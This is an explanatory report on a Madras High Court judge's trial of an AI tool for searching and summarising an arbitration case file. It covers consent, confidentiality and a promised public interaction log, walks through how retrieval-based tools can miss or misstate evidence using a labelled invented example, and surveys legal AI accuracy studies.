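Nine days later his colleague Justice N. V. Anjaria drew a different boundary for AI. He told a conference on dispute resolution that AI could help people see patterns across hundreds of cases but could not decide what should happen in an individual one, according to IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026). The Madras trial falls between his two examples, because the tool was used on an individual case but not to decide it.

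The Andhra Pradesh High Court came closer to the question when it accepted that current AI tools can help organise and summarise information but found that they lack judicial reasoning, moral judgment and an understanding of context, according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*. The first finding supports what Justice Venkatesh did, but the second raises some doubt about it, because choosing which of several hundred letters belong in a ten-page summary depends heavily on context. Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*, reported that the Supreme Court's draft rules of June 2026 would also forbid the use of AI to reach decisions. A ban in those terms leaves the same room for argument about where a decision begins.

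The procedure permits a judge to read the disputed passages of an award himself or to rely on the draft instead. If Justice Venkatesh used the draft to find his way around the award and then read those passages, he delegated searching and typing. If he read only the draft, he gave up part of the judging, even though he alone signed the result.

### Consent to a tool before the deciding judge

The trial's best protection against a complaint of unfairness is that both sides agreed to it. But The Hindu wrote that Justice Venkatesh had "zeroed in on" Superlaw Courts with the concurrence of counsel, which suggests that the judge chose the tool and the lawyers went along with it. The phrase is the newspaper's, and the public accounts do not establish who first brought the tool to the court. If the idea was the judge's, counsel had to respond to a proposal from the person who would soon decide whether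 to uphold their clients' awards.

Refusing would have been awkward. A lawyer who declined might have worried about seeming obstructive, and once one side had accepted, the other would have had to object alone and in public. Counsel also had reason to think about future cases, because only a few judges hear commercial disputes in Chennai and the same advocates appear before them repeatedly. This does not mean that anybody felt pressured on 28 January, and there is no sign that either side wanted to refuse.

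There are good reasons to take the agreement at face value. A senior advocate led for the petitioners, and both clients were large organisations with years of litigation experience. They wanted opposite results, so each would have had a strong motive to object to a tool that favoured the other. They also saw the tool before they agreed to use it.

The trial week gave counsel another way to avoid the tool. A lawyer who disliked it could try it for a few days and report that it did not work well enough, which is easier than flatly refusing a judge. How much this helped depends on details that are not public, such as whether the two sides reported separately or jointly. Each side could speak freely in a separate report, but a doubtful side would have to persuade its opponent before raising its doubts in a joint one. A judge who wanted to remove all pressure to agree could ask each side to reply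 to the registry in confidence, and go ahead only if the registry told him both had accepted.

It is also unclear whose consent the court had. LatestLaws refers to the consent of both parties, and Bar and Bench to the agreement of their counsel. The difference is unimportant for most procedural steps, because advocates speak for their clients. It matters more when a client's papers go into a commercial AI system, and the Bombay Bar Association had advised its members six months earlier to get written consent for that. CMRL and the joint venture had already filed these papers in court, so each side had already seen everything the tool received.

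A construction file also names engineers, witnesses and subcontractors, and some of the applications in the batch concern banks. The quoted passages record that the parties and the Court were satisfied, but do not mention these other people. A court does not normally ask witnesses before it copies or indexes their statements, so this omission is not a defect by ordinary standards. But sending those statements to an outside company's software, with a public link to some of the results, goes further than ordinary copying.

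Even freely given consent does not answer the objection about delegation. Parties can agree on timetables and on how to present their documents, but they cannot agree to have somebody other than the judge decide a section 34 petition, because the Act gives that task to the court. If drafting the facts is part of judging, the two companies' consent cannot make delegating it acceptable. If it is only preparation, the judge could probably have used staff or software for it without asking them.

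The agreement does affect a later appeal. A party that accepted the tool in January, checked the draft in February and then lost would find it hard to argue that the judge should never have used AI. It could still argue that its satisfaction was only "prima facie" and that a problem appeared afterwards. That argument would be much stronger if the party had raised the problem in its report to the court.

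### The open link

Justice Venkatesh promised a separate link, open to anyone, to the exchanges that counsel and the court had with the tool. In a fuller version of the passage, which SupremeToday quotes, he explained that this would "create a comfort level for any person, who reads the order". The offer was unusually generous, because most litigants never learn how a judge or the judge's staff prepared a judgment.

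The interaction log could put counsel at a disadvantage, because a lawyer's questions show what the lawyer is worried about. If CMRL's team asked for every letter about late site handover, Gammon's team could look at the log and see where CMRL thought its case was weak. Lawyers ordinarily keep such preparation private, and they would be foolish to do it on a system that their opponents can read. They might ask the tool only bland questions and do their real searching elsewhere, perhaps with a different AI product. The log would then record all use of Superlaw Courts but give a misleading picture of the part that AI played in the case.

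The judge's queries could also be revealing. In his September speech, as Thyagarajan and Joshi reported, Justice Viswanathan mentioned that an American law firm had reportedly asked Harvey's AI to predict what Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court might ask at a coming hearing. Lawyers value that information, and counsel in Chennai who could see the judge's queries before 12 February would not have needed a prediction. Both sides would have seen the same queries, so neither would have had an unfair advantage, but a judge might hesitate to explore a doubtful idea while others could see it.

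Most of this worry disappears if readers can open the log only after the arguments are over. Justice Venkatesh wrote of helping a person "who reads the order" to see how much assistance the court sought "while deciding the case", which fits a link printed in the final judgment. Counsel's questions would be less useful to an opponent by then, but they would still have some use because the loser can appeal and the same contracts may produce further disputes. The phrase "while deciding the case" fits poorly with the rule that the use of AI ends before the decision, but the judge probably meant the case as a whole.

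How much the log would show is also uncertain. He wrote that readers could ascertain "the level of interaction". A list of dates, users and query counts would be enough for that and reveal little. Bar and Bench understood him to mean that the link would display all interactions, including the questions and presumably the answers.

If it does include the answers, confidential material becomes a problem, because the tool answers with excerpts from the record. The order compares the tool's workspace to a sealed record room, and an open log would let the public see whatever anyone had asked to have brought out of it. Section 42A of the Arbitration Act, added in 2019, requires the parties and the arbitrators to keep arbitral proceedings confidential, with an exception for disclosing an award where enforcement makes that necessary. Whether it covers an arbitration that began before 2019, as this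 one apparently did, is open to argument. A construction file can also contain prices, bank details and complaints about named employees. In November 2026 the Chief Justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court, Alpesh Y. Kogje, named breaches of data privacy among the risks of AI in courts, according to Pratap and Nath (2026), in *Where can AI tools be put to use in legal field?*

Courts work in public. Counsel read documents aloud at hearings, and judgments quote them at length, so once the parties took their dispute from a private tribunal to the High Court, they could not expect all of it to stay private. That argument holds for the passages that matter to the decision, but it is less convincing for the rest of the file. A log would reproduce whatever anyone searched for, not just what the judge needed to quote, and outsiders usually have to apply for other papers from a court file.

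A court could avoid most of the damage by releasing the log with the judgment, publishing its own queries in full and listing counsel's only by date and number. The public has a much stronger claim to know what the judge asked than to see how a lawyer prepared. The published passages do not show whether Justice Venkatesh considered this approach.

### After the February hearing

As of early December 2026, searches by party, case number and tool name had found no report from counsel, interaction log, draft order, judgment or later order in the case, and no second case in which a court used Superlaw Courts. It is not publicly known whether the hearing began on 12 February or whether counsel used the tool for the full week.

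The lack of later orders or reports is weak evidence of what happened in the case. Indian courts produce an enormous number of orders, and the press tends to cover the announcement of a new technology more closely than its results. Searching by name is also unreliable, because two of the early reports call the Russian partner "Mosmetrostory" and Bar and Bench labelled its copy of the order "Ganon Vs CMRC". Searching by case number should avoid these errors, but only if the database includes any later order.

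There are several ordinary explanations: the hearing may have been postponed, the parties may have settled, the judge may have heard the arguments and not yet ruled, or he may have given a judgment that no reporter noticed. The time taken to rule in other cases is little help in choosing between these, because this batch is so large. A different Madras High Court judge, K. Kumaresh Babu, ruled on the construction company's petition on 4 November, nine weeks after the hearing closed. Justice Venkatesh took only four days in the railway case of 2025.

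Justice Venkatesh has since talked about AI in general terms. In September 2026 he told a charity's education awards ceremony in Chennai that AI was dominating the world in every field and would never have a soul, according to the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026). These remarks don't indicate whether the trial of the AI tool went well or badly.

Of the missing documents, counsel's report would be the most informative about the tool, because the two teams knew the file well enough to recognise a wrong answer. The draft order with their corrections would be nearly as useful. The public link would show how much the judge had relied on the tool. He promised it more than ten months ago, and no public copy has surfaced. It is not late if he meant to print it in the final judgment, which he has not yet given.

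## How the tool turns a case file into answers

Superlaw, a start-up in Chennai, makes Superlaw Courts. Most public information about the company is in its job advertisements. Its 2025 listing, *Legal Researcher (Chennai)*, describes a platform that helps litigators, company lawyers and law firms research the law, draft documents and find material in case files. The company called such products "AI paralegal solutions". The new researcher would interview lawyers and judges about their difficulties and work with engineers on training data.

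The listing does not include courts among the customers. If Superlaw now supplies courts as well as law firms, a judge could use its tool in a case where one side's lawyers are paying customers. Nothing suggests this happened in the metro dispute, but before a trial like this one, a court should ask any supplier whether lawyers in the case are its customers.

### What the company advertises

After the January order, Superlaw advertised its product as a "Case Intelligence platform validated by the Madras High Court in January 2026" in *Legal Research Intern*, a listing for law students. LawSikho, a legal training company that also lists internships, repeated the claim in slightly different words.

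Justice Venkatesh recorded only a first impression of the tool after a demonstration, and left counsel to test its effectiveness. His order therefore does not support a claim that the tool had been validated. Engineers would normally validate a search tool by asking it questions with known answers and measuring how often it gets them right.

The listing also describes the platform as "used by actual courts and litigators", although the metro dispute is the only court use on public record. According to the listing, the interns would test the platform on real case files and help the company learn where AI works in litigation and where it doesn't. This is sensible work for a young product, but it means the company has not finished validating its tool.

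No public source names the language model behind Superlaw Courts, the company that hosts it or the price. Microsoft's *Revolutionizing Legal Research with AI-Powered Insight* lists the components of another Indian legal product, the research service SCC Online, including Azure AI Foundry, AI Search and Document Intelligence. The page is marketing and doesn't show that the service is accurate, but a court could learn from it which outside company's technology is involved.

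Where the language model runs determines who receives the case file. If Superlaw runs it on its own machines, the documents stay with one company. If it sends excerpts to an outside model provider, as many start-ups do, a second company receives parts of the file. Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court has said that confidential judicial files cannot go onto public AI platforms and that courts need dedicated ones, according to Bar and Bench's *Develop dedicated AI platforms for courts to protect confidentiality*. A private supplier with a secure system might meet that objection. DAKSH's *AI for Justice* (2026), a report on AI in India's courts, also urges caution with any outside body that lacks a court's ethical and public duties, a concern that a secure system would not fully address.

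### An invented case file

The note the court placed on record describes eight stages: creating a separate workspace for the case, OCR, grouping related papers, removing duplicates, dividing the text into excerpts, indexing, retrieval, and restatement by a component called the "AI Partner". The published passages describe each stage in only a few words, so the engineering methods below are the usual ones for tools of this kind, and some of Superlaw's may differ.

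An example helps to show what each stage does. The parties, documents and numbers in it are all invented. A lawyer asks, "When did the employer hand over the site of Station K?" The file has six documents on eight pages:

1. A one-page letter from the employer, dated 14 March 2012, states that it handed over the site on 12 March.
2. A second photocopy of that letter has a handwritten note by the contractor's engineer: "North side still fenced. Not accepted."
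3. A two-page letter from the contractor, dated 2 July 2012, states that it took possession on 28 June, "except for the northern strip, which the water board still occupies". The second page asks for more time.
4. A faint, crooked page from the site register has the entry "28.06.2012 Possn Stn K".
5. A contract clause runs over two pages. On the first, the employer must give possession of each station site by 1 March 2012. The second adds an exception for land that a public utility still occupies, where the deadline is 1 September.
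6. A one-page letter deals with steel prices.

The dates in the two letters are 108 days apart, and in a real dispute that gap could decide who pays for the delay.

### From paper to searchable text

According to the note, the tool first creates a dedicated workspace for the case. Software usually does this by storing the documents apart from other customers' files, labelling each one with the case and limiting every search to that label. If a label is wrong, a search could include a document from another case or miss one that belongs. The Hindu reported that the judge was told of "controls analogous to those expected in court proceedings", but the published accounts do not explain what those controls meant for access or storage. In the example, all eight pages reach the workspace.

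The metro dispute is more complicated because the batch has at least ten matters and the joint venture had two construction packages. If all the matters share one workspace, a lawyer can find a letter filed in a related petition, but may also get a letter about the wrong package. Separate workspaces would prevent that mix-up but make the related letter harder to find. The reports do not specify which arrangement the court used.

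According to the note, OCR comes next. OCR software typically straightens the page, removes specks, finds the lines of text and estimates the most likely character for each shape. Suppose the second digit of the date on the register page is blurred, and the software gives a 55 percent chance that it is a 3 and a 45 percent chance that it is an 8. It writes "23.06.2012" instead of the correct "28.06.2012", which dates the handover five days too early.

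Errors in dates are harder to correct than errors in words. A spelling check can turn "Oourt" into "Court" because no other common word fits, but it can't detect 23 June misread as 28 June because both are real dates. Many OCR programs record a confidence score for each character or word, which a tool could use to mark the date as doubtful. The quoted passages do not mention such a warning.

Errors of this kind are easy to find in Indian court documents. The machine-read text of Madras High Court's *High Court Standing Orders*, a scanned book of the court's internal rules, contains "High Oourt", "PHEIJIMINARY" and "ooatrol of the Begiatrv", apparently for "control of the Registry". A person can guess what these mean, but a search for "Registry" would miss the line. One page number has become "JOWlll", which nobody could correct without opening the scan. The text of a Delhi High Court circular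 is far cleaner, but item 10 in a list starts with a lowercase L instead of a 1. These examples don't show how accurate Superlaw's own OCR is, and it may be better.

Careful scanning prevents some of these mistakes. Uttarakhand High Court's *Standard Operating Procedure* for digitising case files requires a quality team to send a record back for rescanning if pages are missing. The process must also be able to clean and straighten the images to make them easier to read by OCR. In Chennai, the parties may have scanned their papers years before anyone considered using AI on them. The quoted parts of the note do not mention a check for missing pages, and software cannot easily detect a missing page unless the remaining pages have legible numbers.

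### Grouping and duplicates

Bar and Bench reported that the tool groups related materials and removes duplicates. Software can group papers by date, sender, subject line or reference number, or by how similar their wording is. In the example, the software puts documents 1, 2, 3 and 5 in a group called "site access" and the steel letter in "prices". The heading of the register page is too faint to read, so the software puts that page in "other". This does no harm if the lawyer searches the whole file, but a search of only "site access" will miss the page.

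Removing duplicates is useful in an arbitration file because both sides often file the same letters with the tribunal and then file many of them again in court. Without this step, ten copies of one letter could fill the search results. Software can easily detect identical files, but two scans of the same letter are never quite identical, so it has to compare their text.

One common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs the texts share by the number of distinct runs across both. A 200-word letter has 196 runs, assuming that none repeats. If OCR reads the engineer's six-word note and puts it at the end, the annotated copy has 202. The similarity is 196/202, or 0.97. A tool that treats anything above 0.95 as a duplicate would remove one copy, which might well be the annotated one. If OCR cannot read the handwriting at all, the similarity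 is 1, so even at the strictest threshold the tool would treat the copies as duplicates and might remove the one with the note.

The engineer's note was the only evidence in the file that the contractor objected in March. Seven pages remain.

Even a copy without annotations can matter in a petition to set aside an arbitral award. Suppose the contractor filed a letter as exhibit C-45 and the employer filed the same letter as R-12. If the award mentions only C-45 and the tool keeps only R-12, a search for C-45 could fail, making it harder for the judge to confirm what the tribunal had before it. A safer design shows one copy in the results but keeps links to the others. The phrase "removes duplicates" could describe either design.

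### Cutting the text into excerpts

Superlaw Courts divides the text into "logically coherent excerpts", according to Bar and Bench. Software usually does this by following headings, clause numbers and paragraph breaks, though a language model can also propose the boundaries. The simplest alternative is to cut the text every few hundred words, often with some overlap so that a sentence at the boundary appears in both excerpts. Another is to cut at the end of each page.

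Cutting the contract clause at the page break would leave the deadline of 1 March in one excerpt and the exception in another. Anyone who saw only the first would conclude that the employer was late with the entire site, when it had until September to hand over the northern strip. A tool that recognises the clause number keeps the clause whole. The seven pages then become six excerpts, two from the contractor's letter and one from each of the other four documents.

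An excerpt can contain a whole clause and still miss an exception stated elsewhere in the file. Construction contracts often define terms near the beginning, and the parties may change a deadline by letter two years later. If page 6 defines "site" to exclude utility land, an excerpt from page 90 will not include that definition, however the page is divided. Longer excerpts preserve more context, but they mix several subjects and are harder to match with a narrow question.

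### Finding the right excerpts

The order calls the result of indexing "a reliable finding aid", but the published passages do not explain how the tool searches it. Most current products use a keyword index, a vector index or both.

A keyword index, like the one at the back of a book, is good for finding exhibit numbers and unusual names. It is less useful when people describe the same event in different words. A search for "hand over" would find the employer's letter but could miss the contractor's, which uses "took possession".

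Vector search is meant to solve this problem. An embedding model, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each excerpt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand of them. Developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers, until related texts have vectors that point in similar directions. The tool converts the lawyer's question in the same way and compares it with the excerpts by cosine similarity:

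cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ × ‖e‖)

Here, q is the question's vector and e is an excerpt's. To get the top of the fraction, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom is the length of one vector times the length of the other, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

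With only two numbers in each vector, the calculation is short. If the question is (4, 3) and the employer's letter is (3, 4), their similarity is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. The six excerpts rank as follows:

| Excerpt | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's letter: handover on 12 March | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Contract clause on possession | (8, 15) | 0.91 |
| Contractor's letter, first page: possession on 28 June | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
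| Contractor's letter, second page: request for more time | (7, 24) | 0.80 |
| Site register, badly scanned | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Letter on steel prices | (−3, 4) | 0.00 |

If the tool passes on the top three excerpts, they include both letters. If it passes on only two, the contractor's letter is left out and the lawyer sees only the 12 March date. The register page is left out either way because OCR left so little text to match. The developer usually chooses how many excerpts the tool passes on, and a lawyer may never learn the number.

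A high score means that an excerpt is about the same subject as the question, not that it is true. A letter complaining that the employer had *not* handed over the site could score as well as one confirming that it had. Vectors can also fail to distinguish exact names and dates. The metro contracts covered seven stations, and letters about access to each site may be nearly identical except for the station's name, so a search could return a letter about the wrong station.

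Developers reduce these errors by combining keyword and vector scores. Many then use another model to compare the question directly with each of the top results and reorder them by relevance. Superlaw may do both, but neither step can recover the engineer's note, which is no longer in the index.

### The AI Partner's answer

The final stage turns the retrieved excerpts into an answer. According to the passages Sourav quotes, the AI Partner may only reword or summarise these excerpts "in clear language". The usual method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to give a large language model the question and the excerpts, with instructions to use nothing else, cite its sources and report when the excerpts don't contain an answer.

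In the example, the model receives the top three excerpts and writes: "The employer's letter gives 12 March 2012 as the date of handover. The contractor's letter gives 28 June 2012." Both dates are in the cited letters, and the model is right not to choose between them. But it leaves out the words about the northern strip, so the contractor appears to have accepted the whole site in June.

The answer also treats "took possession" as another way of describing handover, which is reasonable in ordinary English. In a construction dispute, however, the parties may disagree about whether a site counts as handed over if the contractor cannot fully use it. Clear wording can unintentionally decide that issue, even though the note rules out legal reasoning.

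The lawyer now sees one letter on each side, but the evidence in the file favours the contractor. The register supports 28 June, and the engineer's note shows that the contractor rejected the March handover at the time. Every sentence in the answer is accurate, but together they make the employer's case look stronger than it is.

According to the note, the AI Partner "cannot introduce new facts, make assumptions, or apply legal reasoning". If it is a language model, as its job suggests, "cannot" is too strong. Instructions make such additions less likely, but the model still has what it learned in training, which it needs to understand the excerpts. It might write that the employer handed over the site "after a joint inspection" because handovers often follow one, even if neither letter mentions an inspection.

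Some products also compare each sentence with the excerpt it cites and remove unsupported claims. A tool could avoid the risk in rewriting by showing the excerpts word for word, but lawyers would then have more to read, and the tool would be of little help with a draft order.

### What checking the cited page can catch

According to the note, the tool's outputs rest on "identifiable portions of the record", which lawyers and the court can check. This is an advantage over a chatbot that answers from its training data. How much it helps depends on where a mistake occurred.

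| Failure | Effect in the example | Would opening the cited page reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | The register's date becomes 23 June | Yes, if the link opens the scan and a person can read the digit |
| Lost annotated duplicate | The contractor's objection in March disappears | No, because the clean copy matches the answer |
| Split clause | The employer seems late with the whole site | Only if the reader turns to the next page |
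| Missed excerpt | The contractor's letter or the register is absent | No, because the answer does not cite it |
| Dropped qualification | The contractor seems to have accepted the whole site | Yes, because the missing words are in the same sentence |

The misread digit would reach the lawyer only if the tool retrieved the register page, for example to answer a question about the register. The lawyer would then need to see the original image to catch the error. If the link opened the OCR text instead, that text would show the same wrong date as the answer and seem to confirm it.

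A reader who opens every citation can still miss the annotated copy and the register page. To find them, someone has to know they exist or search in another way. The contractor's lawyers would probably remember that their engineer had objected, so their check of the draft order is more useful than a judge's check of its citations. Their memory is less dependable after a decade, especially if new lawyers have taken over the case.

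### Why "not found" can be wrong

The note that SupremeToday quotes says, under the heading "No hallucination or gap-filling", that the tool will report when information "is not found in the documents provided". This is better than inventing an answer, but the tool can give that message even when the information is there.

TNPSC Thervupettagam's *Use of AI in the Madras High Court* (2026), a digest for people preparing for civil service exams, gives a narrower version of the promise, that the tool indicates when the *retrieved* material does not support an answer. The digest is a secondary source, but most of its other lines closely follow the wording in the news reports, so this one probably comes from the note as well. It also describes more accurately how such tools usually work. If a file has 20,000 excerpts and the tool passes 20 of them to the language model, the model receives 0.1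 percent of the file and cannot check whether the answer is in the rest.

In the invented file, a lawyer might ask for the site register entry of 28 June 2012. A keyword search for "28.06.2012" fails because OCR misread the date, and the vector search ranks the page too low. The tool reports that the documents contain no such entry, although anyone reading the eight pages would find it. The condition that information must be in "a traceable form" technically covers this case, but a lawyer reading "not found" would naturally assume that the entry does not exist.

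The tool can also fail when the scans are clear. Construction companies often record delays on bar charts, which OCR may reduce to disconnected dates and labels. An answer may also depend on two documents, and the tool may retrieve only one. For example, finding a handover date may require both a letter that puts it two days after an inspection and a report that gives the inspection date. A tool that retrieves 20 excerpts also cannot count 30 complaints about late access, and it may give a total that is too low without indicating any uncertainty.

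The most serious false negative in a set-aside petition would be to miss something in the award. A judge might ask whether the tribunal considered the contractor's letter of 2 July. If the award calls the letter "Exhibit C-45" or "the contractor's reply", a search for the date could find nothing, and the tool's answer would look like evidence that the tribunal had ignored the letter.

Newer designs can avoid some of these mistakes. A language model can run several differently worded searches, open whole documents and follow references between them. Some models can process hundreds of pages at once, enough for many complete awards. These methods would probably connect exhibit C-45 with the letter of 2 July, but they could not recover a page that an earlier stage had deleted. The published passages describe neither method, though Superlaw may have added them.

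A more useful message would show how far the search went. In the example, it could read, "No match in the text searched. One page was hard to read, and one near-duplicate was left out." The lawyer would then know to open those two pages, which the answer did not cover.

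## What tests show about AI that searches and summarises legal documents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an accuracy test of Superlaw Courts. Researchers have tested many similar systems, and the results give some idea of what the Madras High Court could expect. When given the right pages, these systems make few false statements. But they often leave out things an expert would include, and they tend to miss more in longer files.

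Little of this evidence comes from India. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested language models on the country's public legal exams, and lawyers graded the models' long answers to the exam for Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record. Passing that exam would not show that a model can find one letter in a construction file.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three products that search American law and write answers with citations: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, asked each product 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. They had registered the questions in advance, so they could not later select only the ones the products got wrong.

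An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six, and the Westlaw product on one in three. Lexis+ AI had the highest accuracy, at 65 percent. Ask Practical Law AI searched a smaller library and gave incomplete answers 62 percent of the time. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, an OpenAI model that answered without searching anything.

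These figures are out of date, because LexisNexis had released a new version of its product before the final version of the study came out, and language models have improved a great deal since. The task was also different from the one in Chennai. A research tool has to work out which of two conflicting precedents is still binding, but a tool that searches one case file does not.

However, the products sometimes confused what a party had done or argued with what the court had decided, a mistake that would matter just as much in the metro case. In one answer, the Westlaw product wrote that a court had recognised players' rights in the digital content they made in the online game Second Life. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. A draft order on the metro arbitration would have to keep CMRL's arguments, Gammon's arguments and the tribunal's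 findings separate.

### Comparisons with lawyers and law students

A February 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, was closer to the Madras task. It compared four legal AI products with a group of lawyers on seven tasks, including answering questions about documents, summarising them and putting events in order, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025).

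The products did best at answering questions about documents. Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) shows that Harvey's assistant scored 94.8 percent on this task, while the products averaged 80.2 percent and the lawyers 70.1 percent. Summaries were harder, and the top product, CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, scored 77.2 percent. On chronologies, Harvey and the lawyers both scored 80.2 percent. The summary and chronology scores come from a company blog, Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*. Vals AI's own page repeats the document question scores under chronology, apparently by mistake.

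Based on these scores, a court should trust such a tool more to find a letter than to write the history of a dispute. But the scores probably overstate how well the industry's tools perform, because companies chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew its product from every task but legal research after Vals AI had written the report. The lawyers' score is also a poor guide to how counsel in the metro case would do, since the lawyers tested had not spent years on the dispute.

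In October 2025 Vals AI published a second comparison, using 200 questions on American legal research. Three specialised products and ChatGPT scored higher than the lawyers and finished within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). These results differ greatly from the Stanford results of 18 months earlier, although the two studies used different questions and scoring.

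A randomised trial gives better evidence about how AI affects the time legal work takes. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave law students six legal tasks. Some students used Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources before it answers. Others used o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, or no AI. Empirical Economics of AI's catalogue entry, *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, gives the sample as 127 students.

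The AI tools raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks. If productivity means work done per hour, a three-hour task would take two hours with a 50 percent gain and about 80 minutes with a 130 percent gain. Vincent AI raised productivity without adding hallucinations. The gains were largest in work such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. A judge who relies on a summary of thousands of pages has far more to check than a student doing one of these tasks, which can be finished in one sitting.

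### Summaries of long case files

Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, ran the test most like the drafting task in Madras. They asked 12 language models to summarise 100 American civil rights cases, 83 of which began in 2025. The files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the longest had several hundred thousand words. Legal experts had already written a summary of each case, which typically takes them one to four hours. Dou and colleagues compared the models' summaries with the experts' on 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement.

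The best model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its summaries contained 55.3 percent of the information in the experts' summaries (recall), and 66.6 percent of the information it included matched theirs (precision). The other third was not necessarily false, because true facts that the experts had left out also lowered precision. Ten of the 12 models had precision at least 10 points above their recall, and Dou and colleagues concluded that omission was a bigger problem than hallucination.

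The models missed some kinds of information more often than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0 on three items about settlements. A case has only one filing date, and models find such single facts easily. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, and these usually appeared near the end of the documents. An arbitration file could similarly contain a single late letter that changed a deadline.

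The models did worse on longer files. Gemini's combined score for precision and recall was about 10 percent lower on the longest files than on the shortest. The experts wrote about 1,200 words on the longer files, while most of the commercial models wrote only 500 to 800. The models may therefore have left some things out because they wrote too little, which a court could partly fix by asking for a longer draft.

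A slower method, in which a model read each file piece by piece and updated a checklist after every piece, helped much more. Recall rose by 28 points on average over the summaries from the top five models, but wrong entries tended to stay on the checklist. Even so, a court should ask whether a tool reads every page or only the excerpts it retrieves before it prepares a draft order.

All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of AI agents on legal tasks, found that the accuracy of agents using a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, still fell steadily as the source documents got longer. Giving the agents a stored summary of each document did not help. The largest losses came in tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, where the agents used the summaries in place of the originals instead of as a guide to them. A judge could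 likewise rely on a draft order in place of the case documents.

### Unsupported statements and missed documents

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The systems answered 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers split every answer into separate factual claims and counted those that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

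The best system combined keyword search with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the data protection questions, 1.5 percent of its claims were unsupported or contradicted. But each answer had about 18 claims, and 20.1 percent of the answers contained at least one such claim. Most of those answers had only one or two. 10.7 percent of all its answers contained at least one contradicted claim. The weakest system had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in nearly half its answers to the same questions.

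Das and colleagues then tried 142 new questions from an outside legal expert. On the civil code, the share of bad answers from the same GPT-5 system rose from 8.3 to 33.8 percent. A supplier's score on a standard test may therefore be a poor guide to how its tool will handle lawyers' questions in a particular case.

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates of unsupported claims, between 8 and 29 percent, on 532 questions about Canadian case law. In a separate measure of search, the best setup found 46 percent of the relevant cases in its first ten results and 63 percent in its first 25.

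These search scores understate how well the tools performed. When legal experts read the results for 30 questions, they found that some cases marked as wrong were also relevant. A lawyer can often support a point with any of several precedents, so missing one does little harm. Missing a document from a case file can do more harm. If a contractor gave notice of a delay in only one letter, no other document can replace it. A search tool that is good enough for legal research may therefore be inadequate for a set-aside petition.

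Researchers disagree about where the mistakes start. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) attributes most hallucinations in legal products of this kind to failed searches. Das and colleagues doubt that better search alone would fix the problem, because models also write things that the retrieved text does not support. A court can test the two stages separately by checking which excerpts the tool retrieved before reading its answer, to see whether the search or the writing went wrong.

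### Questions the file cannot answer

Superlaw Courts is meant to report when the documents do not contain an answer. Other systems can do this, but not reliably. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers told language models to write "No answer" when the text lacked enough evidence. When given several passages, Meta's Llama 3.1 correctly separated answerable from unanswerable questions 83 percent of the time. The questions were not about law, and stronger models exist.

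*Beyond Top-K* (2026) had a much smaller sample, but it shows why a court should count both invented answers and mistaken refusals. Five of its 51 questions had no answer in the document, and a system that used vector search answered four of them anyway. Two other systems never made up an answer, but one of them also refused eight questions that the document did answer. A supplier could truthfully advertise that system as never inventing answers without mentioning the refusals.

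A related problem arises when the question itself contains a mistake. Suppose a lawyer in the metro case asks, "Why did CMRL refuse all of Gammon's requests for more time?", when CMRL agreed to one of the three requests described in the 2015 court ruling. A good tool would point out the mistake, but a poor one might just list reasons for the two refusals. Das and colleagues tested this with 26 data protection questions from their legal expert. The GPT-5 system with keyword search gave a bad answer to 30.8 percent of them, about twice its rate on the expert's general questions. Advocates tend to phrase questions in their client's favour, so a court should include some questions with mistakes in any test.

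### Poor scans and human checking

Only one of these studies used Indian court files, and it comes from the makers of Adalat AI, the tool that transcribes testimony in trial courts. In *CourtNav*, Khadloya, Juvekar and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a judge's spoken request and jumps to the matching paragraph. Lawyers who had not prepared the test searched for passages in 15 documents of 50 to 350 pages, including charge sheets, pleadings and orders, with the system and with an ordinary PDF reader.

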